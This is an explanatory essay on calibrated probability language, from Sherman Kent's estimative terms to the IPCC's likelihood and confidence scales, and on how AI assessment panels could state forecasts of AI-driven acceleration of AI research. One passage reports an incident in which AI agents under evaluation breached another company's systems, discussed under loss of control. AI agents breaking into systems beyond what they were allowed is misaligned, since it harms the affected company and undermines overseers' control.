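# Calibrated probability language and conservatism in expert assessments of AI acceleration

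## What calibrated probability language is and who assesses AI acceleration

Calibrated language is a fixed list of words for uncertainty, each with a published meaning. Expert panels use such lists when they advise governments. If a panel has defined "unlikely" as any probability from 0 to 33%, a minister can look it up. Without a list, the minister has to guess what the word means, and the experts who agreed on it may have been guessing too. Psychologists call words such as "likely", "unlikely" and "almost certain" verbal probabilities.

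Climate scientists have used calibrated language for decades, while the international panels that assess AI are only a few years old. Among the judgments these panels have to put into words are whether AI progress is speeding up and how far that might go.

### "A serious possibility"

The standard example of what goes wrong without a list comes from American intelligence. In March 1951 the US agencies issued a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, on whether the Soviet Union or its satellites would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgment was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the text. More than a decade later, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that about twenty specialists had laboured over the draft and that a committee of the intelligence agencies had reviewed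 and approved it.

A few days after publication, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board the same question. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. This disagreement troubled Kent more than the chairman's reaction had. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in the series, and he began to wonder whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on what it meant.

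This is one man's recollection of a handful of colleagues, so it cannot show how widely readers differ, but it does show how a group can agree on a wording without resolving its disagreement. *NIE 29/1* (1951), a follow-up estimate, found no new evidence on whether the Kremlin had decided to attack, but judged that recent developments gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion and repeated "serious possibility" word for word. Someone who had first read the phrase as 20% and someone who had read it as 80% could learn from this only that their number should perhaps go up a little.

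Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary of probability. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but gave that up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and the words could not have conveyed them. On their second attempt, they started with the numbers and used only five grades of probability.

| Kent's term | Central value | Margin |
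|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

The scheme was rough. Its margins left gaps, for instance between 12% and 20%, and Kent defined "unlikely", which he listed as a synonym of "probably not", as a chance of about one in four. He also set rules to go with the table. Analysts were to use "possible" only when something was neither certain nor ruled out and they could give no odds. They were not to modify the word, a rule that "serious possibility" broke. Kent also warned against stacking hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" ought to mean about 56%, which no author intends.

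Kent noticed another problem that the table could not solve. A 30% chance of something grave is highly significant, but an analyst who follows the table and calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than the number warrants. His only advice was that analysts use a few more words in such cases.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, opposed the idea. They thought that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that many readers would miss the defined meaning however carefully the author chose the word. Kent admitted that the second objection was true and said he deplored the fact. He gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary and of printing the table at the back of every estimate.

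### Two senses of "calibrated"

Kent wanted calibrated language, in the sense of words with fixed meanings. Forecasters instead call a source calibrated if the events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Suppose a panel gives fifty separate events a 20% chance each. If about ten of them occur, the panel is well calibrated at that level, but if twenty-five occur, it has been understating the probabilities.

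A panel can define its probability terms precisely and still be poorly calibrated, for example if the events it calls "unlikely" happen half the time. Forecasters can also be well calibrated without defining any terms, as a bookmaker may be when giving numerical odds.

Defined words make a record possible, because no one can score a judgment that doesn't state a probability. *On the Accuracy*, a later article in the same CIA journal, discussed when an estimate should count as wrong. It restated Kent's rule that calling something "possible" is not a judgment of probability; no outcome can prove such a statement wrong. The article also noted that plain quantities are difficult to score, since if analysts estimate 500 of something, it is unclear how many more must turn up before the estimate is wrong.

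Calibration is even harder to judge from a single event. If a panel puts the chance of a large AI acceleration at 20% and the acceleration happens, that outcome alone does not show that the panel was wrong, because events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen. A panel can choose to use calibrated language, but it can build a calibration record only by making many judgments and waiting for the results.

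### What AI acceleration means

AI acceleration is an increase in the rate of AI progress. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. If the time horizon keeps doubling every six months, progress is fast but not accelerating. Progress would be accelerating if the doubling time became shorter.

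The cause that most concerns governments is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Researchers at an AI company write code, design experiments, train trial models and interpret the results, and AI systems now do part of that work. If these systems make the researchers faster, the next model arrives sooner, and if that model is also better at research, it shortens the work on its successor. The loop won't necessarily accelerate. Experiments may still need scarce computing power or weeks of running time, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last, which would reduce the gain from each round.

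Experts disagree about which of these will prevail. Some observers expect fully automated AI research and perhaps a rapid acceleration, while others regard the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET on a July 2025 expert workshop.

One concrete version of the claim is that six years of AI progress, measured at the earlier pace, takes place in two, an average speed three times the old one. Suppose the time horizon had been doubling every six months, which is within the range of four to seven months that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, reported for certain software tasks. Two years at that pace would bring four doublings and lengthen a one-hour horizon to 16 hours. If progress were three times as fast, the same two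 years would bring twelve doublings and a horizon of 4,096 hours, roughly two years of full-time work.

A government that expects the first outcome and gets the second has very little time to adjust, so waiting for proof is risky. In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while delay can leave society exposed. They wrote that governments had initiated the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks.

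Acting in proportion to an outcome's likelihood requires some idea of that likelihood. The same edition describes a slowdown, a continuation of current rates and a dramatic acceleration by 2030 all as "plausible", which is close to Kent's unmodified "possible". A finance ministry can conclude that none of the three is out of the question, but the word doesn't help it decide how much to spend on any of them.

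Governments are already being asked to make such decisions. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP examined their case in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but a much poorer understanding of how much acceleration would follow. Building the capacity to pace research would take money and diplomacy, and would have to be done before the capacity was needed. A government that puts the chance of a large acceleration at 2% has much less reason to pay for it than one that puts the chance at 40%.

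Experts may reply that nobody can know. Kent tried that answer too. When officials were told that something could not be estimated, they would ask what the analysts were paid for, or threaten to take the question to people who knew less. The analysts usually gave in and produced an estimate with conditions attached.

### The bodies that write the assessments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, is the model for scientific advice to governments on this scale and the source of the best-known calibrated scales in science. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares it with the UN's new AI panel in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He explains that governments help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, while experts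 assess the evidence and write the reports. Each assessment cycle takes six to seven years, which allows for extensive review, but if six years of AI progress were compressed into two, that period could begin and end between one IPCC-style assessment and the next.

Both of the main international assessments of AI run on a shorter cycle. The older is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and an interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by the first full edition in January 2025. The report synthesises the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, but does not recommend policies. For the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed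 the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They also used new work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. An independent writing team controls the content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it.

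The team issued two shorter Key Updates between the first and second editions. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025) is dated 15 October 2025. In the Transformer article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the report's leaders explained that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report to capture. Reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain when the first edition came out, but by the time of the article they had become everyday tools for millions of people.

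The second body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel must give the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all countries, an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may also issue thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

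The panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva. Its next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel can publish thematic briefs between annual reports, though Oweke noted that they undergo less scientific scrutiny.

The two AI bodies overlap. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two senior advisers to the 2026 edition, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also members of the UN panel, and the panel's preliminary report cites that edition. If both bodies were to call a large acceleration "unlikely", their judgments would not be independent.

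As of early December 2026, neither body appears to have published a scale of likelihood or confidence terms, or a brief devoted to acceleration. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI named the environment, child safety and governance instruments among the likely subjects of its briefs. But its first brief, which it announced on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, dealt with an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel declined to predict a severe loss of human control or to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, and it gave no odds for either outcome. A further brief, which the UN Innovation Network listed on 20 November as the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, covered the skills, data and institutions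 that countries need to benefit from AI.

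## Stating a claim about AI acceleration that can carry a probability

If a panel writes that AI progress will "likely accelerate", a reader can look up "likely" on a published scale but must still guess how large an acceleration the panel meant, compared with which earlier period, and by when. Panel members who agree that acceleration is likely may themselves have different events in mind, whereas Kent's colleagues all knew what an attack on Yugoslavia was, even though they disagreed about the odds of one.

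### How the two AI panels word it now

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes four trajectories to 2030 developed by the OECD: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It calls all four "plausible", which sets no upper limit on their probability, so a reader could give acceleration a 5% or 60% chance without contradicting the text. The report also finds "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely", but this describes how far experts agree, so it doesn't narrow the range. It would be true whether each expert were confident in a different trajectory or every expert gave each trajectory a 25% chance.

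The same edition uses acceleration in two ways. The executive summary uses it to describe the speed of progress, which could "accelerate dramatically" if, for example, AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The OECD's acceleration scenario mainly describes a level of capability, in which AI systems match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks by 2030. Progress might reach that level by then at a steady, fast pace, or it might accelerate and still fall short. The "could" in the executive summary adds little, because it applies to anything that nobody has ruled out.

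The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in July 2026 that the improvement of AI capabilities "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating", alongside graphs of two measures. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines roughly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, into a single score. The frontier score rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. The second is the time horizon measured by the AI evaluation non-profit METR. It doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards.

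Both lines became steeper, so "potentially" can't express doubt about that. The panel may have doubted that two measures can represent AI capabilities in general, or that the faster pace would last. It may also have meant that the real acceleration was still to come. Elsewhere in the document, the panel describes progress as "in some areas accelerating" and states without qualification that "Empirical measurements show accelerating AI capabilities". The claim therefore appears in three strengths, and an official could quote any of them.

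### Four claims that share one word

People use "acceleration" for at least four claims: that measured capability is rising faster than before, that AI makes researchers faster, that AI is causing the faster rise in capability, and that the process will reinforce itself. Evidence for one of these may be weak evidence for another. A recent study of one AI developer, Anthropic, is relevant to all four.

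METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main results. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and said 1.3 times or three times would not surprise it. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

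That is evidence of a steeper trend at one company. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump by one model with no change in the underlying rate, but he thinks the scores of the company's unreleased models rule that out.

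Whether AI makes researchers faster is a separate question. In early 2025, after both lines in the UN panel's graphs had steepened, a METR trial found that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. A year later, METR (2026) thought developers had probably become faster with the tools, but called its new data very weak evidence of how much. Estimates also depend on the measure used. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff put the speed-up as high as twelvefold. METR gave these polls little weight because staff had answered without much deliberation.

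A twelvefold speed-up of researchers may be compatible with a twofold speed-up of AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of progress. Capability grows through more computing power for training and through better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Cotra suggests 2.5 times as fast if algorithms had supplied two thirds of the earlier growth, and 3 times if they had supplied half. Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. In a simple model that weights the two equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so an algorithmic speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because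 each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but it shows that a panel could go badly wrong if it treated a figure for researchers' speed as a figure for AI progress.

The evidence that AI caused the steeper trend is thinner. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. The 80% figure is also ambiguous. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, but if the 80% applies to the exponent, AI raised it to 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines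 Update*, put the part due to AI at 1.7 times.

The most consequential claim is that AI progress will sustain its own acceleration. A doubled pace does not establish this, because progress could double once and then hold steady at the new rate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the feedback loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if computing power stays fixed. The loop has three links: better models supply more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces better models. In an earlier version of the piece, Davidson argued that METR's findings greatly strengthened the case for the first link. They changed his view of the second only slightly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop later. He concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration had become more likely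 but was far from inevitable.

### The parts of a usable claim

A claim is definite enough to carry a probability if people who disagree about how likely it is would still agree afterwards on whether it came true. To meet that standard, a claim about AI acceleration must specify a quantity, a baseline, a threshold, a date, any conditions, and the evidence that will settle it.

What a claim measures is easily lost when it is retold. METR's estimate was about well-specified tasks, and METR warned that the index might not reflect progress on broader, less defined work, but AP (2026) reported only that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Totals can also mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in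 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total sped up because the faster-growing company made up more of it, which can happen without either company accelerating. A measure of frontier capability could speed up in the same way when a fast-improving developer takes the lead.

A multiple such as "twice as fast" is meaningless without a baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with a period that began in March 2024, just before the UN panel's graph of the Epoch index turns upward. "Twice as fast" by METR's baseline is therefore much faster than "twice as fast" relative to the years before 2024.

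Anthropic's safety policy contains a claim with a clear threshold. As Cotra summarises it, the claim requires the company to observe or expect capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, a probability that the true figure exceeds two is more informative than a yes or no.

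"Observe or expect" also leaves the date unclear. In early November 2026, according to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. A panel that cited the announcement as proof of a measured doubling would be misreporting it, because the company was making a forecast. A forecast needs a date by which others can check it. Based on METR's report, Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

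Some forecasts also depend on a condition. Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems capable of replacing human AI researchers in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs that conditional forecast, but a finance ministry planning its budget needs the overall probability, which also depends on how likely a slowdown is.

Finally, a panel must say what evidence will settle the claim and ensure that someone will be able to see it. Outsiders can't check METR's most important reasons because the supporting data are redacted. Public measures are also limited, because the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Claims about researchers' speed call for experiments. METR's *Measuring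 AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer AI model and gave everyone eight working hours to make the same program run faster. Random assignment makes it possible to attribute differences in the results to the model, but such a short task can't show how much faster a whole company's research has become.

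### The forecast of six years in two

Bengio and colleagues report the closest thing to a complete claim in either panel's work, which they took from a pilot study. By their account, forecasters estimated the probability that near-term AI progress "could compress six years of advancement" into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled generalist forecasters, gave 8%.

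METR (2025) ran the study with the Forecasting Research Institute and published the results in August 2025. The participants were 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The organisers had invited the experts for their experience in technical AI research or in forecasting AI progress. One expert had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done machine learning research. The superforecasters had earned the title through accuracy in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting platform. METR described the sample of experts as unrepresentative and the results as only suggestive.

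Participants answered a more precise question than the panel's paraphrase suggests. They gave the probability that "before 2029, there is a two-year period" in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as it did from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. Effective compute combines computing power and algorithms in one number. To compare two models, the forecaster estimates how many times the older model's computing power developers would have needed to match the newer model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed only half as much for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold.

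The threshold is higher than "three times the pace" may sound, because tripling the pace of exponential growth means cubing the annual growth factor. Suppose effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year, from a fivefold rise in training compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, both in line with estimates that Bengio and colleagues cite. Six years of this would multiply effective compute by about 11 million. To fit the same growth into two years, effective compute would have to grow 3,375-fold each year. If training compute kept growing only fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 675-fold a year. Both groups of forecasters thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. They saw more chance of one in post-training, the techniques developers apply after a model's initial training.

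Bengio and colleagues left out effective compute and the 2029 deadline. They also placed the forecast in a passage on whether automated research could speed up AI progress, although the question covers a threefold acceleration from any cause, including a surge in spending on chips. They wrote that the compression "could" happen, but the participants had judged whether it would. METR's own introduction is also imprecise. It describes a version in which AI first matches top human researchers by 2027 and each later year brings as much progress as the previous three. Those three years run from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, so the baseline is different and probably faster.

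The participants also forecast the same outcome under several conditions. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. Bengio and colleagues wrote only that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%", which a reader could take to include the experts and conclude that their estimate had fallen. If a panel of experts instead agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not. A probability quoted without its condition could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

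No benchmark can compare models of very different ability, so METR's question relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Nobody has been assigned to convene that panel in 2029. METR also saw signs in the participants' written reasoning that some had interpreted the concepts differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on this. Some of the gap between 20% and 8% may therefore come from different readings of the question, which an assessment panel should check before merging the two figures.

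| Part of the claim | UN panel's sentence | Anthropic's threshold | Pilot study's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | AI capabilities | Overall capabilities progress | Effective compute |
| Baseline | Not stated | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | 2018 to 2024 |
| Threshold | Any increase in pace | Twice the pace | Six years' growth in two |
| Date | Not stated | None | Before 2029 |
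| Condition | None | AI is plausibly the cause | None for the 20% and 8% |
| Settling evidence | Two graphs, as illustration | The company's observation or expectation | A hypothetical expert panel |

### Rewriting the UN panel's sentence

The UN panel's sentence mixes a measurement with a forecast, so the first step is to separate them. The measurement needs no probability: "The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards." This replaces "potentially accelerating" with what the panel had seen. Doubts about whether the index represents AI capabilities in general can go in a separate sentence.

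The panel could keep the index for its forecast and ask whether six years of progress will fit into two, but it would have to choose a baseline. Six years of progress comes to about 49 points at the pace before April 2024 and about 92 at the later pace. If the later pace continued, two years would bring about 31 points, or nearly four years of progress at the old pace. The older baseline is closer to the pilot study's, but it makes the claim much easier to fulfil. A panel that wants to warn of a break from present conditions might prefer the newer one, as long as it states that choice.

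The panel must also decide which models count. Unreleased models may show an acceleration sooner, but outsiders can't check their scores, so a public claim probably has to rest on public models. If the panel chooses the older baseline and the two calendar years 2027 and 2028, the forecast becomes:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score among publicly released AI models will rise by at least 49 points, which would have taken six years at the pace before April 2024.

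The forecast should come with a note giving the index version, the date on which the panel will read the scores, and the procedure if Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, revises or discontinues it. The forecast is unconditional, so its probability must allow for pauses, chip shortages and anything else that might slow progress.

The claim about the cause needs a separate sentence, such as "If the score rises by that much, AI's contribution to research will account for more than half of the increase in pace." To settle that claim, the panel would need an evaluator with access to company data and an agreed method for dividing the credit. Until both exist, the panel can report its members' judgments about the cause, but nobody will be able to score them.

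The pilot study's 20% and 8% don't automatically apply to the new forecast. Participants gave those figures in answer to a question about effective compute, more than a year before METR published its findings on Anthropic. Panel members would have to estimate the probability of the new claim before anyone could choose a word to express it.

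## How the IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales work

IPCC authors first rate the evidence for a claim, and only some ratings allow them to state a probability. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out this procedure in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, and authors also followed it for the Sixth Assessment.

The IPCC uses two scales, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the probability that an outcome occurs or is true. Confidence is how well supported a finding is, judged from the evidence and the agreement among experts, and authors express it only in words. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the first has far better support for that number.

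### From evidence to a probability

A chapter's authors decide early on which findings need a collective judgment and which need a range of views. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a personal assessment before discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

The chapter team then rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Robust evidence generally means that several independent lines of high-quality work support the same conclusion. The team also rates agreement in the scientific literature as low, medium or high. If the literature is divided on a question, the team should report low agreement even if its own members are unanimous.

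The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, which determines what the authors may report:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No fixed rule | No fixed rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |
| Low agreement | The two ratings only | No fixed rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |

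Authors who cannot assign a confidence level report only the ratings for evidence and agreement, for example "limited evidence, low agreement". Otherwise they can combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with stronger evidence and greater agreement, but no combination has a fixed level, so two teams could both find medium evidence and high agreement and choose different levels. Authors should report the two lowest levels only for matters of major concern, and explain why they are reporting them.

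IPCC author teams can add a likelihood only if they know enough about the quantity in question. If the processes behind it are poorly understood or cannot be measured, they should rate only the evidence and agreement, and explain what drives the outcome. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, or know its size only to within a factor of ten, they can assign confidence. If they can give a range, they should attach a probability to it where possible. If they can estimate the probability of an event, they can state its likelihood, and if they have a full probability distribution, they should show it.

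IPCC authors may base a probability on statistics, models or a survey of experts, so expert judgment can support a number. However, they should give the probability of an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and they then don't have to state the confidence level. A "likely" that appears alone in an IPCC report therefore implies at least high confidence, which readers who don't know the rule will miss.

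For every rating, authors must also write a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how they reached it from the evidence.

### The likelihood table

The 2010 table has seven standard terms. Authors may also use three others from the previous assessment where appropriate.

| Term | Probability of the outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Standard |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Additional |
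| Very likely | 90–100% | Standard |
| Likely | 66–100% | Standard |
| More likely than not | Above 50%, up to 100% | Additional |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Standard |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Standard |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Standard |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | Additional |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Standard |

Most of these ranges nest inside one another. "Likely" runs from 66% to 100%, so it includes "very likely" and "virtually certain". Kent's "probable", by contrast, stopped at about 87%. Authors are supposed to choose the wording that conveys the most information, so a reader can guess that a team that wrote "likely" was unwilling to write "very likely", although the table doesn't rule out the higher probabilities.

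The nesting matters even more at the lower end of the scale, where a panel would probably have to place a large AI acceleration. "Unlikely" covers both a 30% chance and a 0.1% chance. The 20% and 8% from METR's pilot study would both be "unlikely", though only the 8% would also be "very unlikely".

Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries of the likelihood terms as "fuzzy", so authors need not argue over whether something has a 65% or a 67% chance. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, and say a team with no basis for a probability should report its ratings of evidence and agreement instead. When a team has enough information to give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, it should preferably give the numbers without the term.

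### A climate finding on both scales

In one sentence, the IPCC states with high confidence that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north, is "very unlikely" to undergo an abrupt transition or collapse in the twenty-first century for the scenarios considered. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, used that sentence in a survey of IPCC authors.

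The finding specifies an event, a period and a condition, so the authors can assign it a probability. "Very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. "High confidence" means the authors consider the finding well supported by the evidence and by agreement in the literature. The 2010 rules allowed them to omit the confidence level here, but including it means readers don't need to know that convention.

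Suppose researchers then discovered that the models had omitted a process that might weaken the currents. The authors might still think a collapse had less than a 10% chance, but have only medium confidence in that judgment, so the likelihood term would stay the same and the confidence level would fall. If the new process made a collapse much more probable and the evidence for it was strong, the likelihood term would change and confidence could stay high.

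The IPCC has also published findings with weaker support. Another finding in the survey, made with medium confidence, is that the global mean surface air temperature for 2016–2035 is "very unlikely" to be more than 1.5 °C above the 1850–1900 mean. IPCC authors normally need higher confidence before stating a probability, but here they gave one and disclosed the weakness.

### How the guidance changed

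In the first IPCC assessment, only Working Group I, which covers physical climate science, used formal uncertainty language. In the second assessment, Working Group II, which covers impacts and adaptation, added statements of confidence. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, traces the first attempt at a common standard to guidance that Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote in 2000 for the Third Assessment. Chapter teams adapted the guidance to their own literature. This made sense to specialists but did little to help readers compare findings. Working Group III, which covers ways of limiting climate change, did not adopt the guidance.

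For the Fourth Assessment, the IPCC (2005) gave authors separate tables for confidence and likelihood, but used numbers to define the terms in both. "High confidence" meant about an 8 out of 10 chance of being correct, "medium confidence" about 5 out of 10 and "low confidence" about 2 out of 10. "Likely" meant a probability above 66%.

When an author used the likelihood and confidence scales together, the event's overall probability was unclear. If a finding puts an event's chance above 66%, and the finding has an 80% chance of being correct, the overall probability could be as low as about 53%. Kent had warned about the same effect when analysts wrote "we believe it likely". The working groups also took different approaches in the Fourth Assessment, and Working Group III reported only evidence and agreement.

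In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and recommended Working Group III's approach as the standard for all three groups. In their guidance note, Mastrandrea and colleagues made evidence and agreement the common starting point and removed the odds from the confidence scale. They wrote that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". The IPCC kept the note for the Sixth Assessment, partly so that readers could compare that assessment's findings with those of the Fifth.

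A revision is now under discussion for the Seventh Assessment. The IPCC's *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025) included a workshop on methods of assessment, partly to strengthen the assessment of uncertainty. The chair wanted recommendations before authors first met, since changes are harder to introduce once work has begun. The workshop took place in Reading in February 2026. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which the workshop's organisers prepared and the IPCC has not reviewed or endorsed, still refers to the 2010 note.

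The background paper suggests borrowing from GRADE, a framework that medical researchers use to judge how far they can trust a body of evidence. Researchers using GRADE check for five problems: bias in the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates, and journals' tendency to publish some results more readily than others. IPCC authors choose among three evidence ratings and decide for themselves how to weigh such problems. The paper also proposes supplementary guidance for particular kinds of evidence.

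According to the University of Reading, which hosted the event, participants produced recommendations for the IPCC to consider. The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of Working Group I's first draft for 10 August to 2 October, so authors would have to apply any later change to text reviewers had already seen.

### How authors apply the scales

Kause and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors from several disciplines in 2018. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 69% of earth scientists and about half of life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered these questions, so the gap is a rough estimate. One respondent from the social and engineering sciences asked what the likelihood was "that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things", a question the scale doesn't suit.

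The same authors often departed from the grid. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to leave out the confidence level and report the two ratings alone for just one combination, low agreement and limited evidence. When Kause and colleagues presented this combination, only 12% of respondents declined to assign a confidence level. The format may have encouraged them to pick one, although declining was an option.

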